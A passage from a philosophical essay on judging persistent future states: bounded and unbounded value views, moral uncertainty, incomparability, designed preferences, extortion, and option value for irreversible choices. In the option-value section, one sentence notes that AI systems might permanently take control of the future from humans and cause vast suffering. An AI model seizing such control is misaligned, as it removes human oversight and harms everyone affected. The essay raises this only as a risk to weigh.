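A ceiling on value seems to help, because a good future can come close to it without using every galaxy. Suppose a world with x units of good has a value of x/(x + 1), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. If one unit is the yearly total of good in common-sense utopia, that future has a value of 0.5. The reference best, with 100 units, has a value of 0.99, so common-sense utopia now counts as mostly great.

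But this works only if we ignore the rest of the universe. Suppose that other civilisations have already produced a million units. Humanity can then move only a short distance along the curve, and over that distance the curve is almost a straight line. The reference best therefore adds about 100 times as much value as common-sense utopia, whose score goes back to 0.01. Since the universe may well be infinite, a view that puts a ceiling on its total value is linear in practice, and therefore fussy.

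To stay easygoing, a view has to put the ceiling on the difference humanity makes. Such a view can rank an option higher even though it is worse for the universe. Imagine that aliens have produced either 0 or 10 units of value, with equal probability. Option A adds 5 units in either case, so the universe ends up with 5 or 15. Option B adds 16 if the aliens produced nothing and subtracts 4 if they produced 10, so the universe ends up with 16 or 6. An even chance of 6 or 16 is clearly better than an even chance of 5 or 15. But if the ceiling on humanity's contribution is low, adding 16 units counts as hardly better than adding 5, while subtracting 4 counts as much worse, so the view ranks option A above option B.

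Even if we accept this, we still have to decide how to treat a world that contains both good and bad. With G units of good, B units of bad and a curve f that levels off, there are two possibilities:

- **Counting jointly:** subtract first and then apply the curve, so that V = f(G - B).
- **Counting separately:** apply the curve to each and then subtract, so that V = f(G) - f(B).

The vast mixed civilisation has 12.4 units of good, from its fortunate beings, and 1.25 units of bad, from its sufferers. Its value is near the ceiling if the good and bad are counted jointly. If they are counted separately, the good is also near its own ceiling, so the extra good does little to make up for the bad. The table uses the curve above and sets the reference best to 1.

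| Case | No ceiling | Ceiling, counted jointly | Ceiling, counted separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty future | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent dictatorship | 0.000025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Contented subjects | 0.00025 or 0.0000125 | 0.025 or 0.0013 | 0.025 or 0.0013 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Vast mixed civilisation | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Reference best | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Counting good and bad separately makes a bounded view fussy because the amount of bad that a mostly great future can contain stays fixed however large the civilisation becomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilisation spread across all 10²² stars within reach. If a utopia around one star is enough to get halfway to the limit on good, then one star system full of suffering gets halfway to the limit on bad. The civilisation would fail to be mostly great even if only one part in 10²² of it went wrong. The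 same fraction of the world's wealth of about $400 trillion would be four millionths of a cent. If there is no limit on how much bad can count, a mostly great future can contain even less of it.

Counting jointly gives an easygoing view, but it has a problem that Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale tipping. A civilisation with a million units of good and a million units of bad has a value of 0. Adding one happy solar system brings its net total to one unit and its value to 0.5. It seems wrong that such a small change could take a universe full of misery from no better than extinction to mostly great.

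A commenter called OscarD suggests avoiding this with what is effectively a variable value view, on which one more happy solar system would barely change the result. MacAskill agrees that this solves the problem, but replies that one still has to ignore the rest of the universe, and that the view isn't separable and would probably favour extinction.

This is because a ceiling limits how good the future can be, but very bad futures can still get worse. If the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst cancels out an almost certain chance of the best. We could also limit how much bad things can count, but then we would have the same problem as the Saturation View, where adding vast amounts of suffering to an already terrible world hardly matters.

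Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy. They show that it is hard to construct an easygoing view without implausible implications. But fussy views have implausible implications too, and we can't infer how likely a view is to be true from the number of views on each side. Someone who finds scale tipping easier to accept than the total view's gambles has a reason to keep an easygoing view.

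### Is common-sense utopia really a near-total loss?

Many people will think that any theory on which common-sense utopia loses 99% of the achievable value must be wrong. MacAskill and finm also find this intuitive. They intuitively strongly prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. But they reject this intuition because of the arguments above.

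They can reply that a state with a low score may still be good in itself, and that even if the gamble is better, it may be wrong to risk other people's existence without their consent. These replies remove only some of the strangeness. Many people think it would be wrong to choose the gamble, and would also be horrified to learn that it was about to happen through natural causes, without anyone choosing it.

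The result also depends on where we put the top of the scale. In the five-factor model, about 0.6% of futures are mostly great if we take the future at the 99.99th percentile as the best feasible one, and 5% are if we take the one at the 99th. So the label "fussy" partly reflects the choice of benchmark. Moving the top of the scale multiplies every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ratios between futures. On the total view, the vast mixed civilisation is eleven times as good as common-sense utopia wherever we put the top.

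Finally, some moral views don't allow scores like these. Someone may think that freedom and happiness are too different to trade off at any fixed rate, or deny that one world can be better than another from an impartial point of view. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't consider such views unreasonable, and they acknowledge that the claim that we can compare all outcomes is a substantive assumption. Without it, we can't say what fraction of the achievable value a flaw removes.

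People who think freedom and happiness can't be traded off at any fixed rate can still rank some of the cases. Common-sense utopia is better than the permanent dictatorship in happiness, freedom, justice and care for nature, so they don't need to know how much each one matters. It is better than the future with the contented subjects in the same way. But the vast mixed civilisation has both far more happy beings and far more suffering than common-sense utopia, and without some rate of exchange between happiness and suffering, neither future is better.

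## Judging when our values may be mistaken

Each verdict so far depends on a moral view that may be wrong. The people who would live in a future state may not share our view. Philosophers have argued about population ethics for decades, and we have to make many decisions before they agree.

Sometimes this uncertainty doesn't matter, because the rival views agree. Tarsney and Thomas showed that if enough people and animals have lived elsewhere or before, the average view, like the total view, ranks the vast mixed civilisation above common-sense utopia. We will ignore this background population here so that the two views disagree, with the total view favouring the mixed civilisation and the average view favouring common-sense utopia.

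### Following the likeliest view

The simplest rule is to follow whichever view you think is most likely to be right, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory. Greaves and Ord (2017) criticise this rule in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*. If you divide your confidence among many views, your favourite may have a probability of only 10%, and the rule could make you choose an option that you are 90% sure is much worse. It also gives you no reason to find out what the other views imply, even if they are almost as likely.

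The third fault is that the answer depends on how we count theories. Suppose you give 40% credence to the total view, 30% to the average view, and 30% to a variable value view that behaves like the average view in large populations. If these are three theories, the total view is your favourite and the mixed civilisation ranks higher. If the last two are versions of one theory, that theory has 60% and common-sense utopia ranks higher.

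### Averaging over the views

We could instead treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts and take an average. If p₁ is the probability that the first view is right, and v₁(A) is the value of option A on that view, the expected choiceworthiness of A is

EC(A) = p₁v₁(A) + p₂v₂(A) + ... + pₙvₙ(A)

Greaves and Ord call this expected moral value. *Moral Uncertainty*, a book by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), is about choices of this kind. Unlike My Favourite Theory, the formula accounts for how much is at stake on each view. If you are 60% sure that A is slightly better than B, but B is vastly better on the remaining views, B can have the higher expected moral value.

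To use the formula, we need to put the views on a common scale. In an example from Greaves and Ord, population A has 4 people at 50, and population B has 16 people at 25. Moving from A to B raises the total by 200 and lowers the average by 25. If each view has a probability of one half, B seems better by 87.5. But the average view doesn't specify what one unit of average wellbeing is worth in units of total wellbeing. If we multiply all the average view's values by a million, which doesn't change how it ranks options or gambles, A comes out much better.

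One of the two main ways to set the scale, the content-based method, is to find something the views have in common. For example, raising the wellbeing of a fixed population is good on both views. Raising 10 billion people by one point each adds 10 billion to the total and 1 to the average, so we could treat these two gains as equal.

A structural method uses only the spread of each view's values and ignores what the views are about. Variance normalisation aims to give each view equal influence by rescaling its values so that all the views have the same variance across some list of outcomes. We can use our five cases and the reference best as the list, counting the contented subjects at +20 and the empty future as 0 on both views. We then divide each view's values by their standard deviation, which is about 293 trillion on the total view and 34.7 on the average view.

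| Scale and case | Total view | Average view | Even chance of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-based: common-sense utopia | 8 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Content-based: vast mixed civilisation | 89 trillion | 0.09 trillion | 44.5 trillion |
| Variance: common-sense utopia | 0.03 | 2.31 | 1.17 |
| Variance: vast mixed civilisation | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The mixed civilisation ranks highest on the content-based scale if the total view has a probability of at least 0.9%, but on the variance scale that probability has to be above 88%. The choice of scale therefore matters far more than whether someone leans towards the total view or the average view.

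Each method involves a further arbitrary choice. If we set the content-based scale using a population of 10 trillion instead of 10 billion, common-sense utopia wins at even odds. If we drop the reference best from the list used for the variance scale, the threshold falls from 88% to 51%, although the two states we are comparing have not changed.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find the same sensitivity in an example from *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025). They divide their confidence equally among three views: one with no limits on how good or bad things can get, one with limits on both, and one with a limit only on how good things can get. A cautious option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with the rest split between a near-best future and extinction. A bold option gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

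If all three views give the same value to the gap between extinction and the best feasible future, the bold option is far worse than extinction, because on the third view the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good. Under the variance method, the two options are almost equal, with the cautious one slightly ahead. A third method, which compares the views two at a time to find something each pair agrees on, strongly favours the bold option.

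They reject scales fixed by the best or worst feasible future because such scales depend on the size of the universe. When astronomers discovered in the 1920s that the universe was far larger than they had thought, anyone using such a scale would have had to cut the weight of the view without limits to less than a billionth of what it had been. That seems absurd, since learning that more is at stake shouldn't make us ignore the view on which size matters most.

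### A parliament of moral views

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain, so they can give way on questions that matter little to their view in return for support on those that matter more.

John Nash's bargaining rule picks the option with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. The rule doesn't require measuring both sides' values on a common scale, because multiplying one side's values by a million makes every product a million times larger and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged.

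Suppose the total and average views have equal numbers of delegates, and the empty future follows if they fail to agree. With totals in trillions, common-sense utopia scores 8 × 80 = 640 and the mixed civilisation scores 89 × 8.9 ≈ 792, so the mixed civilisation wins. If the permanent dictatorship would follow instead, we have to subtract what each side would get under it before multiplying. Common-sense utopia then wins, with 7.98 × 78 ≈ 622 against 88.98 × 6.9 ≈ 614 for the mixed civilisation.

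Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that any bargain depends on how much power each side has and what happens if they fail to agree. In real negotiations these are facts, but in an imaginary parliament somebody has to make them up. Using a parliament therefore spares us from choosing a scale but requires us to choose a fallback. The parliament is more useful for finding options we had overlooked. For example, both groups of delegates would accept the reference best, because it ranks first among our cases on the total view and joint first on the average view.

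### Why large populations favour the total view

Greaves and Ord show that if we average over moral views, our conclusions tend to match the total view's when populations are large, even if we think that view is probably false. Imagine adding one person at +10 to a population averaging +80. On the total view, this always adds 10. On the average view, it lowers the value by 7 if there were nine people already, but by only 7 billionths if there were ten billion. For any fixed scale for comparing the two views, and any probability above zero that the total view is true, its gain eventually outweighs the average view's loss as the population grows.

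The same happens with extinction. Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 7 billion people in each century. People alive today could lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing. On the total view, the expected gain is equivalent to 700 million lives, and the loss to 7 million. On a person-affecting view that counts only present people, there is almost no gain to offset the loss. The net gain on the total view is about 99 times the net loss on the person-affecting view. If we weight each view by its probability, the sacrifice is therefore worth making even if the total view is only about 1% as likely to be right as the person-affecting view.

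In Greaves and Ord's example of settling 100,000 planets, the ratio is 100 million to one. Both calculations use a content-based scale, on which the two views agree about the value of helping someone who already exists. Greaves and Ord say that on a structural scale, whether the total view outweighs the other view depends on the details.

Strictly, the view that prevails is a critical-level view. Giving some probability to several critical levels has the same result as using their weighted average. Someone who divides their confidence equally between the total view, which has a critical level of zero, and a critical level of 20 should act as if the level were 10. At that level the mixed civilisation is worth -11 trillion a year, so uncertainty about the total view can make a large population look very bad as well as very good.

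A rival view avoids being swamped only if its objection to the larger population keeps growing as the population grows. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious view they left out meets this condition, but views that focus on suffering seem to. On the asymmetry, the mixed civilisation counts as -10 trillion, and doubling its size doubles the loss. If we divide our confidence between the asymmetry and the total view, and a unit of suffering is equally bad on both, the mixed civilisation beats common-sense utopia only if we give the total view a probability above 11%. However large the civilisation is, that threshold never falls below about 10%.

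### The charge of fanaticism

This way of handling uncertainty looks fanatical if it lets a tiny probability that the total view is right settle what we should do. In Bostrom's example of Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger promises you a huge reward in return for your wallet. You are almost certain that he is lying, but if the promised reward is large enough, the expected value of handing over the wallet is positive. Similarly, an absurdly small probability that it is wonderful to set cats on fire shouldn't affect how we treat cats, however much would be at stake if that view were right.

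Greaves and Ord reply that we shouldn't abandon expected value because of such cases. People sensibly insure their homes although they will probably never make a claim. Greaves and Ord think the case of the total view is more like home insurance than like the mugger, because an honest inquirer should give it and other critical-level views a probability of at least about 1%. Most people also don't find it repugnant that the view tells us to prevent extinction.

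That is a good defence for moderate probabilities. But even if we give the total view one chance in a trillion, the method implies a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, with lives barely above the combined critical level. Greaves and Ord accept that this is closer to the mugging and may require changing the method for extreme cases, but they don't say where those cases begin. This matters for persistent states because their enormous populations make small probabilities decisive.

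### When no ranking exists

Greaves and Ord leave out views on which some states can't be ranked or the rankings are circular, because they don't know how to include such views in the average.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good, but we can still compare them. Suppose someone can't rank common-sense utopia and the mixed civilisation. If the two were equal, raising everyone in common-sense utopia from +80 to +81 would make it better than the mixed civilisation. But the person may still be unable to rank them after this improvement, which suggests that they weren't equal before it. Critics reply that the person may just be unsure which is better, or that "better" may be too vague a word to settle such a close case.

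We should also be careful about which differences we blame for the lack of a ranking. In *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, Nebel (2015) calls values incommensurable when no single numerical scale can measure them. He thinks the idea can help with population ethics, but denies that a difference in size alone makes two populations incommensurable. The conflict between happiness and suffering is a more plausible reason why our two cases can't be ranked.

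A judge who finds no exact weight for suffering relative to happiness can use a range. MacAskill estimates that, once we allow for moral uncertainty, suffering and other bad things should count about 4 to 10 times as much as good ones. With a weight of 4, the mixed civilisation is worth 59 trillion a year, well above common-sense utopia's 8 trillion. With a weight of 10, it is worth -1 trillion, below even the permanent dictatorship. Common-sense utopia beats the dictatorship at every weight in the range, so the judge can assert that ranking without ranking the mixed civilisation against either.

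Chang thinks that when options are on a par, we can rationally choose by committing ourselves to one of the values involved. This view is attractive for choosing a career but less so for choosing a persistent state, because the commitment would bind people who had no part in it.

Choices between unranked options can also add up to a loss. Suppose we swap common-sense utopia for the mixed civilisation, then swap that for a version of common-sense utopia in which everyone is at +79. Neither swap need be for something worse, but we end up worse off than we began. We should therefore judge the whole series of choices as well as each one.

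Larry Temkin makes the more radical claim that "better than" may not be transitive. Suppose a population of 10 billion people at +80 repeatedly doubles, and everyone's wellbeing falls by one point each time. Each step looks like an improvement, because twice as many people have almost equally good lives. After 79 steps, everyone is at +1, and many people think this is worse than the original population.

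Most philosophers conclude that at least one of these judgements is mistaken. Temkin thinks they could all be right, because what matters in a comparison can depend on what we are comparing. The number of people may matter most when we compare neighbouring populations, and their quality of life when we compare the first population with the last. If so, we can't assign each population a single number for how good it is, because the judgements form a cycle and no set of numbers can be ranked in a cycle.

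A judge can still compare two states on this view, but should always name the alternative. If three available states form a circle, each is worse than one of the others, so none is best. We then need another reason to choose among them, such as fairness or a duty to people alive now. Temkin's view also has a serious drawback, since someone who always accepts what looks like an improvement could pay for each step round the circle and end up where they started with less money.

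### Whose approval counts

Perhaps we should leave the verdict to the people who live in the state, since they know what their lives are like and we may have the wrong values. But their approval is evidence that the state is good only if they would be less likely to approve of a bad one.

Suppose that in an ordinary society, widespread approval is three times as likely if life there is good as if it is bad. If we start with even odds, learning that people approve should make us 75% confident that their lives are good. The contented subjects would approve in either case, because their rulers designed them to, so their approval should leave us at 50%, although a protest from them would be much more informative.

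Forethought gives another reason to worry about designed preferences. Much moral progress happened because the victims of injustice organised, went on strike and argued their case, but a society could create digital minds that never complain about their servitude. Farmed chickens and people who never come into existence can't campaign either, so the lack of complaints from these groups is little evidence that nothing is wrong.

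Parents and schools shape what children want, and evolution shapes what everyone wants, so we can't dismiss approval merely because it has a cause. We should ask instead whether the cause would have produced approval however badly people's lives went. Parents usually adjust to what makes their child thrive, while the rulers in case 3 only need their subjects to be obedient.

Idealised reflection is meant to correct for mistaken values by asking what people would approve of if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned without mistakes and had as much time to think as they wanted. Like the informed-desire view of wellbeing, it deals with ignorance but may not help if rulers have engineered their subjects deeply enough.

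We would also have to decide how people should reflect. Forethought lists several choices: how to resolve conflicts among someone's values, how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple principles, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far someone may move from where they started. The contented subjects might end up rejecting the regime if they may question their love of it, but not if that love is a fixed starting point. "What they would approve of on reflection" therefore has no definite meaning until we make these choices, and we will make them using our own values.

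### Would reflection lead a society to the good?

Even if we don't know what the best future is, we might trust a society that thinks carefully to find it. Some readers of drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that, under good conditions, even a global dictator would work out what was best and do it. If they were right, the permanent dictatorship would be much more promising than its +2 suggests.

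Forethought argues against relying on people's current agreement about values. People today agree that health and wealth are valuable, but that agreement, like the agreement between accounts of wellbeing, may not survive once somebody can design minds. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views could move far apart as they do more, just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but can be far apart after a hundred miles.

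History gives only limited support for optimism. Many modern values look like progress to us, but we acquired our values from the same history, so we would probably have approved of whatever values it produced. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, people might now regard more authoritarian values as progress. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, in which case the trend could end when human labour no longer matters.

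The essay's main argument is a dilemma about the nature of ethics. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people avoid learning them or don't want to act on them. If there are none, there is little reason to expect people with different starting points to reach exactly the same view. Even two people who both want to maximise happiness could disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best, and each might regard the other's ideal future as a near-total loss.

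This argument depends on the earlier claim that the best futures are a narrow target. On an easygoing view, people wouldn't need to agree so precisely. The first half of the dilemma is also weaker than the second, because someone who finds a moral truth strange at first can come to care about it later.

Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes about facts and logic, but people may ask them only how to get what they already want. Greater wealth might make people more generous, since most of us want only so much for ourselves. The evidence for this is poor so far. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income.

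### Trade and threats

Forethought is more hopeful about trade between people with different values. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a minority accepts the total view. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other reachable galaxies, and each group would get almost everything it wanted. People can also share resources. For example, those who value only bliss and those who value wisdom might agree to create beings who have both.

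Trade works less well when both groups care about scale. If each wants to fill every galaxy with its own favourite kind of life, neither can gain a galaxy without the other losing it. Similar values can make a bargain harder. Two people who want to worship different gods may find less to trade with each other than either would with an environmentalist. Trade also doesn't promote views that nobody in power holds, and a majority might ban something that a minority values highly.

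Forethought's main worry is threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat, and if he gives in, she may use the resources for something he considers worthless. By his own values, he would have been better off if he had never had to deal with her.

A few such threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Suppose that in the reference best, people carry out threats that leave 1% of the beings at -100. On the total view, this removes about 2% of the value. On the view from the last section that caps good and bad separately, it removes 56%, and the future no longer counts as mostly great. So whether trade improves the future may depend on whether a society can prevent extortion, and Forethought isn't sure everyone would agree to a legal system that did so.

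MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would have an expected value of less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments about convergence and trade have since led him to raise that estimate to 5% to 10%. These figures are personal judgements, but they show how much a society's value can depend on what its members can later correct or exchange.

### Two checks on the judge

Judges can also check their verdicts for bias. One likely bias is a preference for the familiar. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Among customers with the more reliable service, 60% wanted to keep it and 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58% wanted to keep their less reliable service and 6% chose the more reliable one.

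Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. People who think it would be bad to increase something should consider whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If they think both changes would be bad, they should explain why the present level happens to be the best, since most possible levels are not.

Someone might think that a civilisation whose members have a much greater capacity for happiness than we do would be worse than one with our familiar ups and downs. They would probably also object to reducing people's capacity for happiness. They would then need a reason to think that our current capacity is the right one. Evolution doesn't provide one, because it favoured traits that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those traits made their lives go well.

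Bostrom and Ord also consider the answers that the change might be risky or that its transition costs might exceed the benefit. Risk remains a serious reason for caution with persistent states, but transition costs matter much less, because people bear them once and the benefits could last for millions of years.

Bostrom and Ord add a second test that deals with transition costs more directly. In their example, a poison in the water supply will damage everyone's intelligence, so doctors offset the damage with a permanent enhancement. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were originally. Hardly anyone would put more poison in the water to prevent this. If the higher intelligence is welcome then, it is hard to see why it would have been bad to enhance people when there was no poison.

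The test works best for small changes to something we can have more or less of. Bostrom and Ord accept that it is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely to include the best one. The contented subjects also differ from us in whom they admire and why, which isn't a matter of degree, so the test is little help in judging them.

The other check is to ask how past generations would have judged our world. Bostrom and Ord imagine a group of *Australopithecus*, our distant ancestors, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. They could not have foreseen literature, music or most of our humour, so they would have overlooked much of what makes the change worthwhile. We may be making the same mistake when a future civilisation seems alien and we can't see what its inhabitants enjoy.

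But past critics would sometimes have been right. Someone from 1800 might be shocked by our religious doubt and also by our factory farms, which now supply a large part of the more than 70 billion land animals that people slaughter each year. Many of us would reject the first complaint and accept the second. We can use this comparison to test our reasons for condemning a future. If we object that its people have abandoned a custom we value, we have reason to doubt ourselves, because earlier generations often said the same about us. We have much less reason to doubt ourselves if we object that someone is suffering, as a hundred billion beings are in the mixed civilisation.

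## Judging what cannot be undone

Checks like these catch some mistakes before we make them, but for most decisions we also rely on catching mistakes afterwards. A government tries a tax, sees what happens and repeals it. We can't learn by trial and error in this way if nobody can leave the state of the world we choose. If we chose badly, the harm goes on for as long as that state lasts. Everyone who comes later also loses choices they would otherwise have had, and that loss counts against the decision when we make it, even if the decision turns out to have been right.

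"Irreversible" is hard to define. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* more usefully treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far an action's effects would fade if we stopped sustaining them and how far we could reverse them if we tried.

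*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes lakes that sewage has filled with algae. When the sewage stops, the lake doesn't recover by the same path, because the algae now hold the nutrients and recycle them when they sink. The trout may need many years to recover, and may never recover if another species has taken their place. Fisher and Hanemann treat irreversible damage as a recovery with an infinite delay, or at least one longer than anyone's planning horizon. By that standard, a collapse that takes ten thousand years to repair is irreversible for everyone who lives through it, but it takes up only 1% of the history of a civilisation that lasts a million years.

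The lake also shows that doing nothing can be the irreversible choice. We can stop treating the sewage if we later find that the lake was never in danger, but if we leave it untreated and the trout die out, treating it later won't bring them back. The more cautious option is therefore the one that leaves more choices open, even if it requires doing more.

### What an open choice is worth

Economists first calculated the value of keeping a choice open when studying whether to develop wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed that someone who ignores the chance of learning more will be too quick to develop the land. The derivation below follows a simplified version from *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989).

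We can develop the land now, which can't be undone, or preserve it and decide again later. Let B₁(1) be the present benefit of developing and B₁(0) the present benefit of preserving. The later benefits, B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ), depend on something we don't yet know, θ, such as whether a plant that grows there will yield a medicine. E stands for expected value.

If we develop now, there is nothing left to decide:

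V(develop) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

If we preserve the land but learn nothing more, we will later pick whichever use is better on average:

V(preserve, no learning) = B₁(0) + max(E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)])

If we preserve it and learn θ before deciding, we can pick whichever use is actually better:

V(preserve, learning) = B₁(0) + E[max(B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ))]

Option value is the difference between the last two:

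OV = E[max(B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ))] - max(E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)])

The value of learning θ can't be negative, because someone who learns θ can always ignore it and do what they would have done otherwise. The value is positive whenever learning θ might change the decision for the better. This holds even if the person isn't averse to risk.

Fisher and Hanemann give a partly invented example about a wild relative of maize on a remote Mexican mountainside. Preserving the area has only a 25% chance of ever benefiting farmers. The expected later benefits are $0.76 billion if we preserve it and $3.11 billion if we develop it. Even so, the option value is $0.33 billion, so we should develop now only if the present benefits of developing exceed those of preserving by more than $0.33 billion.

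A positive option value doesn't always favour waiting, because waiting has disadvantages too. Traeger (2013) gives the exact rule in *What's the Option?*. We should act now only if the value of acting now rather than never exceeds the option value plus the value of being able to act later without having learned anything.

People seem to grasp the value of keeping options open. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, report strong experimental support for Henry's prediction that someone who expects to know more later will make a less irreversible choice today.

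### A constitution that lasts for ever

Suppose a world assembly can make a constitution permanent. The constitution has a 0.6 probability of being the right one, which would be worth +100, and a 0.4 probability of being the wrong one, which would be worth -100. Leaving things as they are is worth 0.

Fixing it now has an expected value of

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (-100) = 20

If the assembly waits, learns the truth and then chooses, it will fix the constitution only if it is right:

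0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

If the assembly waited and learned nothing, it would still fix the constitution, for an expected value of 20. The option value is therefore 60 - 20 = 40. Under Traeger's rule, the assembly should wait, because acting now rather than never is worth 20, which is less than the option value plus the value of acting later without learning, 40 + 20 = 60.

This calculation assumes that the people who decide later will act on what they learn. Suppose they do so only with probability q, and otherwise fix the constitution regardless, which is worth 20. Suppose also that there is a probability r that they lose control while they wait, perhaps to a coup, and that this is worth -50. The value of waiting is then

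W = (1 - r) × [60q + 20(1 - q)] - 50r

| Probability that later deciders use what they learn | Value of waiting with no risk of losing control | Value of waiting with a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 22 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 14 |
| 0 | 20 | 6 |

Suppose the risk of losing control is 20%, and let q be the chance that later people act on what they learn. Waiting is then slightly better than fixing the constitution now if q is 0.5, and worse if q is 0.25. The two options are equally good when q is about 0.44. So we need to estimate both q and the risk of losing control before we can decide whether to wait.

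The assembly also has to learn something by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann assume that we learn about the land at the same rate whether or not we develop it, for example because biologists are studying its plants. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information. A constitution may be somewhere in between, since nobody knows quite what it is like to live under one until people try. The assembly could ask one country to adopt it for fifty years, and would learn much more than from fifty years of debate.

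### Would our descendants use the option?

Some people use option value to argue that humanity should survive even if we aren't sure its future will be good. They say we lose little by surviving and may gain a great deal, because extinction is permanent and survival leaves the choice open. Our descendants will know more than we do, and if they conclude that the future would be bad, they can decide not to settle space, or even let humanity end.

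*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people in a terrible future are very unlikely to be able or willing to reflect carefully and agree to stop. If they were, the future would probably not be so terrible. The post quotes a similar argument from Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). People would have to be wiser and less selfish than we are to give up settling space for moral reasons, but such people would probably settle it well. Most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who will make worse decisions than we would.

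The constitution example shows why this objection is so strong. If the constitution is right, later deciders will make it permanent whether or not they use what they learn, so their willingness to learn matters only if the constitution is wrong. Suppose they are always willing when it is right and never when it is wrong, which makes them willing 60% of the time. Waiting is then worth only 20, the same as making the constitution permanent now, so the option value is zero. If their willingness were unrelated to whether the constitution was right, the same 60% would make waiting worth 44, before allowing for the risk of losing control. We therefore need to estimate how wise our descendants will be in the futures that have gone wrong, because their average wisdom is a poor guide to the value of waiting.

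The two dictatorships among our cases look bad in this respect. In the permanent dictatorship, only the leader could use the option. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a Forethought paper, suggests that a dictator could choose never to learn what is good if learning it would change his preferences. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview by 80,000 Hours (2026), MacAskill says that people tend to examine their values because they have to deal with others, which a sole ruler doesn't have to do. The contented subjects are even less likely to use the option, because their rulers designed them not to want it.

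People might also want to use the option but be unable to. The forum post quotes a warning that this could happen if humans scatter through space before they have thought carefully about what to do there. AI systems might also permanently take control of the future from humans and cause suffering on a vast scale. A commenter on the post adds that keeping options open has a "disvalue", because one of the options is losing control and ending up with the worst kind of future. The term -50r in our formula represents this disvalue.

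But the objection doesn't show that the option is worthless. One writer whom the post quotes at length thinks it makes reducing extinction risk quite a bit more important. Our descendants may discover something that changes which risks look worst, for instance about how to compare infinite amounts of value. Even a thoughtful society would have some risks of terrible suffering to reduce. And if many people come to think that creating good lives matters more than preventing bad ones, this may be a sign that the future contains more of what they value. The writer objects to people who give such views a probability of only 1% to 20% and conclude from option value alone that preventing extinction should be the top priority.

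Both sides also concentrate on futures with either very good or very bad people in charge. A future can be bad because its people have made a mistake they would be willing to correct. In the vast mixed civilisation, a hundred billion beings may live at -100 because their owners think they are software. If the owners learned the truth and brought these beings up to +10, the civilisation's total would rise from 89 trillion a year to 100 trillion. On a view that counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness, it would rise from -1 trillion to 100 trillion. Correcting the mistake is also much easier than choosing extinction, because it doesn't require everyone to agree to stop existing.

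Option value is therefore a reason to favor survival mainly to the extent that we expect bad futures to result from errors people can correct. The forum post recommends that people who want to help the long-run future put some of their effort into improving how it goes if humanity survives, rather than leaving that to their descendants. It doesn't conclude that anyone should make extinction more likely.

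### When it is right to fix something for ever

Lock-in can be good, because waiting can be the worse choice. In the constitution example, with q = 0.5 and a 20% risk of losing control, waiting is only slightly better for the assembly. If it became more than 62.5% sure that the constitution was right, it should lock it in. If later deciders were certain to use what they learned, the assembly should wait until it was 75% sure. If there were also no risk of losing control, it should wait for as long as it had any doubt.

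These thresholds assume that a wrong constitution does as much harm as a right one does good. Basic rights and bans on atrocities are different because a mistake would usually do much less harm. Suppose a permanent ban on torture has a 0.95 probability of being right, and is worth +100 if right and −20 if wrong. Fixing it now is worth 94. Waiting and learning the truth is worth 95 if nothing goes wrong, so the option value is only 1, and a 0.7% chance of losing control in the meantime is enough to make waiting worse.

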